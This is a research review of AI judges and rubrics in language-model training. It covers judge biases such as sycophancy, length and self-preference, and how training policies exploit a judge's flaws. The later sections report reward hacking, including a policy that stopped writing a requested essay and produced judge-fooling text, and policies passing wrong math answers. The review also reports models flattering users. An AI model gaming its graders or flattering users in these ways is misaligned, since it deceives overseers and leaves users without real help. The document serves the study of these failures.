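Grouping recovered about a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% recovered almost nothing, so excessive length wasn't the whole problem. A fuller version of grouping also rewrote each group and added a condition that cancels that group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the detailed ones, beating the weighted sum on both. But the untrained model scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria, so rearranging the criteria recovered only part of the loss. Physicians wrote the criteria, but another language model graded the answers.

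This decline doesn't occur in every domain. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine, but in creative and practical writing they preferred the model trained with the ordinary weighted sum. A rubric that rewards coverage may do little harm when the user wants a fuller answer.

### The same rule in a longer list

Judges can also apply the same rule differently depending on which other rules accompany it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess 500 conversations against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published guidelines for its models. Each judge assessed every rule separately and then all 57 together. Depending on the judge, verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and were nearly always more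 lenient when the rules were assessed together.

In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the model told them to "try it for a few weeks". Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this answer as breaking a rule against giving regulated advice when given that rule alone, but flagged no violations when given the full list of rules.

Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent when its verdict on the whole list of rules doesn't match what its separate verdicts imply. This happened in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some increase would be expected even if the judge read each rule the same way in both cases. If a judge checking rules one at a time wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time, independently for each rule, then 57 checks will produce at least one false alarm in 68% of harmless conversations. The lenient verdict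 on the whole list might then be the correct one. The study has no correct answers to check the verdicts against, although some of its examples look like real mistakes. In one example on the project page, a user who felt "a bit buzzed" asked about taking over from a drunker driver, and the model told them to drive. As the judge, GPT-OSS-120B found a violation of the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when it saw that rule alone, but not when it saw all 57.

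Changing the judge and changing the text both helped. Training one judge to match its own separate verdicts reduced its inconsistency from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules to add explicit priorities and exceptions changed about a fifth of conversations from inconsistent to consistent, and about 4% from consistent to inconsistent. Requiring judges to go through the rules one by one helped three of them but made two worse.

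Liao and colleagues didn't train a policy with these judges, so the effect on a finished model is unknown. In principle, though, a lenient judge can keep a rule from affecting training. If the judge passes both the melatonin answer and one that recommends asking a doctor, the rule gives the better answer no advantage, however clearly the constitution states it.

### When a model writes the rubric

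People who blame the judge can reasonably reply that a language model often writes the rubric too. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics in Meta's experiment and, without being asked to, defined supportiveness as validating the user's views. The rubrics in the Scale AI study came from a collection whose makers had automated the writing. If models tend to confuse support with agreement, or quality with coverage, that confusion can enter the rubric before any judge applies it.

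*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse AI judges' own rubrics are than rubrics written by experts. The researchers collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Experts then wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. The researchers tested how often judges picked the better answer with no rubric, with their own rubric, and with the experts' rubric.

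| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Across the seven judges tested, using the experts' rubrics instead of the judges' own added 22 to 28 percentage points. Sampling more rubrics from a model didn't close the gap. Five automated methods for writing rubrics recovered only 26–54% of the experts' criteria, and most of the criteria they produced matched none of the experts'.

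One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The experts' rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the calculation instead, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate. A user might well approve of getting a number right away, even one based on a made-up rate.

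The gap is probably smaller on everyday requests. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. That also explains why a judge without a rubric could do worse than chance. When the criteria are obvious, as in a request to shorten a cover letter, a model may write an adequate rubric.

This result partly supports each side. The same judge was far more accurate with a better text, as the third view predicts. But models wrote the poor texts, and they also made mistakes when judging with the good ones. Even the best judge was wrong on about 15% of pairs with the experts' rubrics, although some of these pairs may be ambiguous. In some cases the judge noted that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because the explanation was better.

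There is also direct evidence that judges can apply the same text differently. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, asked three fairly small models to rank answers under Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. They also had each model score the answers on 89 behaviours, and used those scores to estimate how much each behaviour contributed to that model's rankings. Sycophancy counted in an answer's favour with Gemma 3 12B, made almost no difference with Qwen3 14B, and counted against an answer with GPT-OSS 20B. All three models used the same text, so in the notation above the difference came from $b_{\text{judge}}$. Because each estimate relied on the model's own scores, scoring errors may account for some of the difference, and stronger judges might agree more closely.

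Judges can disagree even more when they have no rubric. In the science comparison from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the untrained model's answers in about 1% of pairs and another in about 90%, so the choice of judge almost completely determined which model won.

Gaebler and colleagues then showed that a more explicit text can correct this kind of bias. They added a separate penalty for sycophancy to the reward. To score sycophancy, a grader checked whether the substance of the model's answer differed from that of fresh answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. They then used the adjusted reward to choose the best of several existing answers to each prompt, and trained the models to imitate those choices.

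Gaebler and colleagues asked each model to rate a piece of text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. As the penalty increased, the two ratings moved much closer together for all three models, including on types of text that were not in the training data. Because the models only imitated answers from a fixed set, the experiment doesn't show whether a policy under reinforcement learning would find ways around the new item. Some difference between the ratings also remained under the strongest penalties. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to imprecise grading. If the grader gives the more sycophantic answer the lower sycophancy score, even a large penalty can favour that answer.

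## Whether AI judges err differently from human raters

When three small models ranked answers under the same constitution, one ranked answers higher for being sycophantic and another ranked them lower. A developer choosing between an AI judge and a group of people therefore needs to know the direction and size of that particular judge's biases, and whether human raters are biased in the same direction.

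Researchers measure a judge's bias in two ways, which can give opposite results. They can show the judge two equally good answers and count any consistent preference as bias, or they can compare the judge's choices with people's and count only the difference. Suppose people pick the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time and a judge picks it 60% of the time. The first method finds a bias towards length, and the second finds a bias towards brevity.

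### Position

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs of identical answers, for which the only fair verdict is a tie. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Each judge's bias score was the share of pairs where it picked the first answer minus the share where it picked the second. No judge scored above 0.04, a net difference of two pairs out of 50, and Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible.

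That is probably too optimistic, because a tie is an easy verdict when the answers are identical. When the items differed, all nine of Kohli's judges favoured the answer labelled A, and Soumik cites a 2026 benchmark, JudgeSense, in which eight of nine judges tended to pick A regardless of content. Soumik's own judges were also less steady on real pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 400 pairs of chatbot answers in both orders, and any disagreement between the two runs counted as a tie. It tied 32.8% of pairs, although some were ties in both orders. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria reduced the tie rate to 12.5%.

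The tie rule lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Accuracy fell by up to 11 percentage points because the rule discarded correct verdicts that the judge reached in only one order. Averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, discards fewer of them. For example, a judge that gives the better answer a probability of 90% in one order and 45% in the other still favours it, with an average of 67.5%.

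None of these studies reports a figure for position bias in human raters. This gap matters little for training, since randomizing the order of the responses turns the bias into something close to noise.

### Length and formatting

Soumik tested length with 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, almost three times as long but with no new facts. Another set paired plain prose with the same content in markdown, the markup chatbots use for headings, bullets and bold type. A positive score means the judge favoured the padded or formatted version.

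| Judge | Padded over short | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude preferred the concise answer by a net six pairs out of 50, so it may be close to neutral, whereas Llama preferred the padded answer by a net 22 pairs. The judges that preferred concise answers also detected missing content. In 25 further pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, and all five judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time.

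On formatting, two people compared 30 of the pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to show what people in general prefer, and a larger study suggests that people like formatting more than these two did.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgments with people's on five features of answers: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. A language model then rewrote each answer to add more of the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, because rewriting changes an answer in other ways too. Three people judged each pair, and the majority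 decided.

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to four reward models and to three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). For each feature, they calculated how often a model picked the version with more of that feature ("skew") and how often it disagreed with the human majority ("miscalibration"). A model can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, if people pick the longer answer in one half of the pairs and a judge picks it in the other half, they have the same skew but disagree on every pair.

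Models picked the version with more of the feature in over 60% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. The paper uses the same 39.4% as the baseline for an experiment on retraining reward models, so the figure seems to describe the reward models, not the three language-model judges. Choosing at random would disagree with the majority in 50% of pairs. However, the pairs were meant to differ in only one respect, so some majorities probably rest on weak preferences that another three people would have reversed.

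Models and people agreed more about lists than about any other feature. The reward models picked the list version about as often as people did, and disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. People may therefore share much of the preference for formatting that Soumik found in judges, at least for lists.

The evidence on length conflicts. Length was one of the two features on which Bharadwaj and colleagues' language-model judges departed furthest from people, with the judges more favourable to padding. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, found the reverse in answers that nobody had altered. They used 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, and a second dataset of answers that people had graded against detailed rubrics. For each judge they fitted

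$$z_{\text{judge}} = \beta\, z_{\text{human}} + \gamma x$$

Here $z_{\text{human}}$ is how much people prefer one answer to the other, $z_{\text{judge}}$ is the same for the judge, and $x$ is a feature such as the difference in length. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much the feature adds to the judge's preference beyond what people's preference explains.

For length, $\gamma$ was negative for all six judges on both datasets. On Chatbot Arena it ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. When people like two answers equally, making one longer by a standard deviation multiplies GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by $e^{-0.54}$, or 0.58. The judges also gave less credit than people did for creative and engaging answers, and more for bold text.

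The two studies may both be right about the people they sampled. Maia Polo and colleagues used votes that users cast on answers to their own questions, without having to explain their choices. Most of Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants were paid and had to justify each choice in writing, which may have made them notice padding. The Arena data are also observational, so voters could have liked something else that longer answers tend to have. Either way, replacing Arena voters with an AI judge would probably reduce the reward for length, even if the judge still favours some padding.

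When the user has set a length limit, as with the cover letter, a bias toward longer answers separates following the instruction from approval and benefit. Without a limit, the bias mostly separates approval from benefit, because a longer answer can look more thorough but take more time to use.

### Self-preference

A judge that prefers its own answer to another model's may be right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated deserved from undeserved self-preference by using maths, factual and coding questions whose answers a program can check. Eleven open models, mostly from 2024, compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The test of whether a preference was deserved used only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

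When the largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. Both results can hold because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose its answer is correct in 90 of 100 pairs with only one correct answer, and it chooses its own answer in 86 of those 90 and in 8 of the other 10. Then 86 of its 94 choices of its own answer are correct, or 91%, even though it chooses its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

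The 86% figure is still hard to interpret, since a model that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognise the solution whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge preferred it to the better answer. They counted only the excess preference for the judge's own answer as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, just 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline.

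The remaining self-preference varied by model and task. On factual multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B still favoured their own wrong answers by about 20 percentage points. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were roughly 20 points less likely to favour their own inferior summary than another model's. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced undeserved self-preference, and that more reasoning reduced it further. But with the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped some judges and made Qwen models worse.

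Newer judges vary just as much. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 ordinary requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, and a choice counted only if the model made it with the answers shown in either order. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues measured how often the same model chose a given answer in both orders when both answers came from other models.

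Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three were close to neutral, so "self-preference" is a misleading name for what the typical judge in this group does. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, 31 points above its baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, 23 points below its baseline of 42%.

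Language models produced the quality scores, though human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal classification on 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. The baseline also only partly controls for stylistic preference. A judge that scores bulleted answers higher, and also writes them, will score its own answers higher without recognising them. This is a flaw in a test for self-recognition, but such a stylistic preference is the part of self-preference that a policy could learn to satisfy.

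In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in prose style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 ready-made sentences, so judges could not recognise a model by its prose. The models then scored all the sets, including their own, from 1 to 7. Some judges seemed to favour their own sets strongly. Kimi K2.6, for example, rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than the rest, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's sets highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after controlling for the quality of the sets and the severity of the judges, and excluding two judges that barely distinguished between sets. When the analysis let self-preference vary by judge, the average was again not significant, but the differences between judges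 were large.

Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had made each set, sometimes falsely. The label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the label "another language model", regardless of who had made the set. When they repeated the test on research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score. Developers can avoid this bias by leaving authorship out of the judge's prompt.

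These self-preference figures have no natural human equivalent, because human raters normally compare answers that models wrote, not their own. Self-preference also doesn't favour a particular target, since an answer that resembles the judge's writing may be better or worse at following the instruction, pleasing the user or helping them.

### Sycophancy

Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that AI judges favoured sycophantic answers far more often than people did. They wrote questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" One answer in each pair agreed with or flattered the user more than the other. The three language-model judges picked the more sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for the human majority.

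With 100 pairs, chance could move the human figure by about ten points either way and the judges' figures by about eight, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. If the two answers are otherwise equally good, a judge that picks the sycophantic one 80% of the time gives it an unearned bonus of about 1.4 in the notation used earlier, while people, who pick it 50% of the time, give it none.

The comparison may exaggerate the gap a little. Human raters could declare a tie, which the paper's formula counts as not preferring the sycophantic answer, whereas its formula for the judges allows only a choice between the two answers. If a tenth of the human verdicts were ties, a 50% preference for the sycophantic answer would become 56% with ties excluded. The participants were also reading replies to somebody else's opinion, and a person who holds that opinion, such as that modern art is lazy,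 might enjoy the agreement more.

The four reward models picked sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, although they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. All four were trained on the same large collection of preference comparisons. On this test, the general-purpose judges favoured sycophantic answers far more than the models trained specifically to predict preferences did.

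The three judges date from 2024 and 2025, and there seems to be no direct replication with newer ones. The judges in the 2026 results described earlier were applying a constitution or a rule against flattery, so those results don't show how newer judges choose between answers without either.

AI judges can detect flattery when asked to. In a validation check for *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a language model's labels for conversations matched those of human raters 79.0% of the time, while the raters matched one another 72.9% of the time. The model's ratings of flattery and agreement also tracked human ratings at least as closely as human ratings tracked one another. This suggests that a judge asked only which answer is better may notice the flattery and count it as a merit, or at least not as a fault. Rating how much praise an answer contains is also easier than deciding whether the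 user's work deserved it, which may be why the same kind of model does worse when given a rule against flattery.

### What people reward

Human raters could still be a poor alternative if they too prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta, whose rubric experiment found small effects from the judge's wording, also looked for this preference in three public datasets of human comparisons:

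- HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, in which crowdworkers play the part of users and pick the more helpful answer
- Chatbot Arena, in which real users vote on answers to their own questions
- Community Alignment, in which people from five countries compare answers, in a project designed to capture differences in values

A language model graded how much each answer supported the claim in the user's message, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the last column is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

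| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Leaving out ties makes these figures easier to compare with the results on sycophantic pairs. When the answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, well below the AI judges' 75–85%. The comparison is rough because ordinary answers differ in many ways, and the more agreeable one may have been better for other reasons. The grader was itself a language model, although two other graders found gaps in the same direction.

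Much of the human preference for agreement was reasonable, since agreeing with a true claim is correct. On true factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. A reward model trained on such data could still learn to favor agreement even when the user is wrong. If most users in the dataset are right, agreement predicts the preferred answer fairly well, and the labels don't show which agreements were justified.

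Chatbot Arena is the exception to this reassuring pattern. On moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, its voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, the largest gap among the categories the paper lists. For the same kind of claim, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. As the stakes rose from low to high, the overall gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

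A likely reason is that Arena users vote on replies to their own messages. A user who describes a quarrel with their sister and reads that she was wrong has a personal reason to like the answer. A crowdworker playing the part has much less reason to like it, and a participant in a study of values may be thinking about what a good answer would be. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a similar point about the three protocols, and recommend checking how often a dataset rewards agreement where the user needed correction, then reweighting it.

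The GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits this pattern. OpenAI suspected that thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks contributed to the model's sycophancy, and those clicks came from the users its answers flattered. Before launch, expert testers raised doubts, but trial users did not. The episode makes user ratings look like a worse safeguard against sycophancy than the 50% figure for hired raters would suggest, although the clicks are only a suspected cause and the episode involved no comparison with an AI judge.

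For the café owner, the choice of human rater could therefore matter as much as the choice between a person and a model. The owner might well give the praise a thumbs-up. A hired rater with no hopes for the café would be more likely to notice that only one of the two answers mentions the rent. A language-model judge without a specific instruction about flattery might also prefer the praise.

### Vagueness

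A vague answer makes many broad claims and explains none of them. For example, a vague answer about the benefits of exercise might mention weight, fitness and general well-being, while a specific one would explain how exercise reduces the fat around the organs and so lowers the risk of diabetes. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness mainly on research questions about language technology, because people who ask such questions clearly need detail.

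The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of these pairs, which is worse than chance. The three language-model judges also differed most from people on vagueness and length. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so the comparisons used in training may seldom have penalised them.

This bias towards vague answers moves a judge away from instruction, approval and benefit together. People liked the vague answers less than the models did, and a vague reply to a specific question neither does what the user asked nor helps much. Sycophancy differs because flattery pleases some users, so a judge that rewards it may be tracking approval at the expense of benefit.

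Some of the reward models' leanings were already present in their training data. In 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one answer contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the amount of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models had apparently learned modest patterns in the data and applied them more consistently than people do.

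Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by retraining the reward models. They took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. The other answer remained the preferred one, so each new pair taught the reward model that the feature doesn't make a worse answer preferable. They fine-tuned the models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

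Retraining reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed their scores on a general test of reward models. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. For length it fell by only 3.4. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the models had not favoured those features more than people did, and retraining made them favour the features less than people did.

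Whether that last change is a failure depends on what the reward model is meant to predict. If it scores flattery lower than the average rater does, it predicts approval less well but may be a better guide to benefit. The researchers didn't test the remedy on the three language-model judges, which were the ones that favoured sycophantic answers more than people did.

### The biases compared

In the table below, a bias separates two targets if it can lead a judge to reward an answer that serves one better and the other worse. The human figures come from different tasks and groups of people, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen if a developer replaced particular raters with a particular judge.

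| Bias | AI judges | People | Targets it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | At most 0.04 on identical answers (Soumik), but a clear lean towards A in Kohli's test | No comparable figure | None, if the order is random |
| Length | From +0.44 to −0.12 on padded answers (Soumik) | Arena voters favour length more than all six judges tested (Maia Polo and colleagues) | Instruction from approval when there is a word limit; otherwise mainly approval from benefit |
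| Formatting | Choose markdown 53–97% of the time (Soumik) | 57%, from two annotators; a stronger liking for lists in a larger sample (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Approval from benefit, when the format adds nothing |
| Self-preference | From 31 points towards their own answers to 23 points against (Yang and colleagues) | No natural equivalent | None consistently |
| Sycophancy | Choose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | About 50% on the same pairs; 52–59% in ordinary data when answers differ (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | Approval from benefit |
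| Vagueness | Reward models disagree with people on over half of pairs; language-model judges also depart widely (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Choose the vague answer less often than the models do | None; the vague answer usually serves all three worse |

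## Whether training enlarges small judging errors

Tests of length, flattery and vagueness use a fixed set of answers. During training, the policy keeps writing new answers and shifts towards whatever the judge scores highly, so a judge that rarely errs on a fixed test may err far more often on the answers of a policy trained on its feedback.

An invented example shows how far apart the two error rates can be. Suppose a judge correctly scores nearly every answer at about 5, but gives 9 to one kind of worthless answer that makes up one in 10,000 answers before training. A test of 738 answers has a 93% chance of containing none of these, so the judge will probably look faultless. But under ideal training with $\beta = 0.3$, the four-point lead multiplies the odds of the worthless answer by $e^{4/0.3}$, or about 600,000, so it makes up 98% of the trained policy's output. Real training is shorter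 and may never sample the rare answer, so finding out how often this happens takes experiments.

### Test scores against training results

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison, run by researchers at Meta and Yale. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a reference judge to grade answers to general instructions from 0 to 9, and trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its grades. Some of these judges gave a grade straight away, while others reasoned in writing first. Most of the judges that reasoned had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning.

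Each small judge then supplied the reward for training policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout training, the reference judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 prompts not used in training. The table shows how well each small judge agreed with the reference judge on a fixed test of 738 examples, alongside what happened to the policies trained on its rewards. Agreement is corrected for chance, and 100 means perfect agreement.

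| Judge used in training | Agreement on the fixed test | Reference judge's scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Fall |
| 8B, reasoning, not taught the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fall |
| 4B, reasoning, taught the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, reasoning, taught the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |

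The five agreement figures are within four points of each other and don't distinguish the failures from the apparent successes. Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the top grade of 9 from their own judge, while the reference judge's grades for them fell. With a larger judge, the reference judge's grades peaked higher and fell later. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent the fall.

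The apparent successes were also reward hacking. Scores from the reference judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. When Liu and colleagues read the answers of one such policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. One user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The policy instead produced text that served only to get a high score from the judge. It did the same in all 100 or so answers they inspected.

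On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, this policy won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons with GPT-4.1 as the judge. That put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. So the trick worked on a judge that had played no part in training, with different prompts and a different scoring method.

The reply failed on instruction, approval and benefit alike. The user asked for an essay and didn't get one, is unlikely to have liked the reply, and got no help from it, whereas a flattering answer at least pleases the user.

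The failure is so crude that anyone who reads a handful of answers will notice it, so it is dangerous mainly where models do both the judging and the checking. The reference judge's prompt had rules against such answers from the start, but they didn't help, and neither did rewriting the prompt to target this pattern. Still, the reference judge had taught the training judges, so they may have shared its weaknesses, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the reference judge. Policies built on two other models didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard. Both fooled judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

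A judge's accuracy does matter. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school mathematics. Wang could check every answer, but the judges saw only the problem and the proposed solution. The results below are for a policy with half a billion parameters. "Ranking accuracy" is the chance, measured before training, that a judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

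| Judge | Ranking accuracy | Wrong answers accepted: start → steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy: start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

The most accurate judge was the most reliable late in training, and across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, more accurate judges were fooled less by the end. But every judge in the table accepted more than twice as many wrong answers late in training as at the start. The middle three were almost equal at the start but differed widely by the end, so a small difference on a fixed test is little help in choosing a judge.

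No combination raised the policy's accuracy on new problems by more than about four points, even though the judges accepted more and more of its answers. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, a larger policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one made no detectable gain. So where the smaller policy's accuracy merely stayed flat under a judge, the judge may not be the cause. However, its accuracy fell under the weaker judges and did not fall under the direct reward.

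The answers that fooled these judges were fluent solutions containing a mistake. In one, about three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, every step was right until the last, which gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A user who doesn't check the sum may be quite satisfied, so an answer like this can win approval without benefiting the user, unlike the missing essay, which did neither.

### Which flaws a policy finds

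A judge may have many flaws that a policy never exploits. To be reinforced, a bad answer has to occur in training and the judge has to reward it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction that developers can make before training. If the policy writes $N$ answers per step, a share $p$ of them are of some worthless kind, and the judge accepts that kind with probability $a$, then the expected number of rewarded bad answers per step is

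$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

With 256 answers per step, a kind of answer that makes up 4% of the total and gets past the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. A kind that makes up 1% and gets past the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The policy is therefore expected to exploit the first kind first, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Earlier work had identified 14 kinds of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept even though they can compare each answer with the correct one. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never wrote these by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers mixed them into its fine-tuning data at various rates before starting reinforcement learning.

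Exploitation appeared in 12 of the 36 main runs, which together used seven judges. In all 12, the policy first exploited the kind of answer with the highest exposure. That was also the kind the judge accepted most often in only 6 of the 12. Six further runs used just two kinds of worthless answer, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different outcomes, and exposure predicted correctly in all six. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

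Here too, a judge's overall accuracy predicted poorly whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge happened to be more lenient towards the kinds of worthless answer that the policy was already writing.

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, meaning those that the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, there were none. GRPO's way of comparing answers within a group explains much of this. When a judge either accepts or rejects each of eight answers, an accepted one has the advantage

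$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

where $q$ is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts 20% of answers, as on the hard problems, the advantage is 1.9. If it accepts 65%, as on the easy ones, the advantage is 0.7. A worthless answer also gains ground on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. One that gets through 60% of the time does well against ordinary attempts that get through 20% of the time, but loses to attempts that get through 65% of the time.

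This is some reason for optimism about common requests. A capable model asked to shorten a cover letter will usually write several decent drafts, and a worthless draft would have to beat them. Without the planted examples, the policy didn't exploit any of these flaws within 300 steps. Newer judges can also be much stricter. One 27-billion-parameter model released in 2026 accepted each of the 14 kinds on at most 1.5% of problems.

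But the mathematics judges were given the right answer, and no such answer exists for a cover letter. The exploits in this study also replaced the solution, so a good solution could compete with them, whereas a flattering opening or an unnecessary paragraph can be added to a good answer. If all eight drafts are good, that addition may decide the ranking, and an easy request then offers no protection. The 350-word essay was not a difficult request either, and the policy in the Meta and Yale study still stopped writing it.

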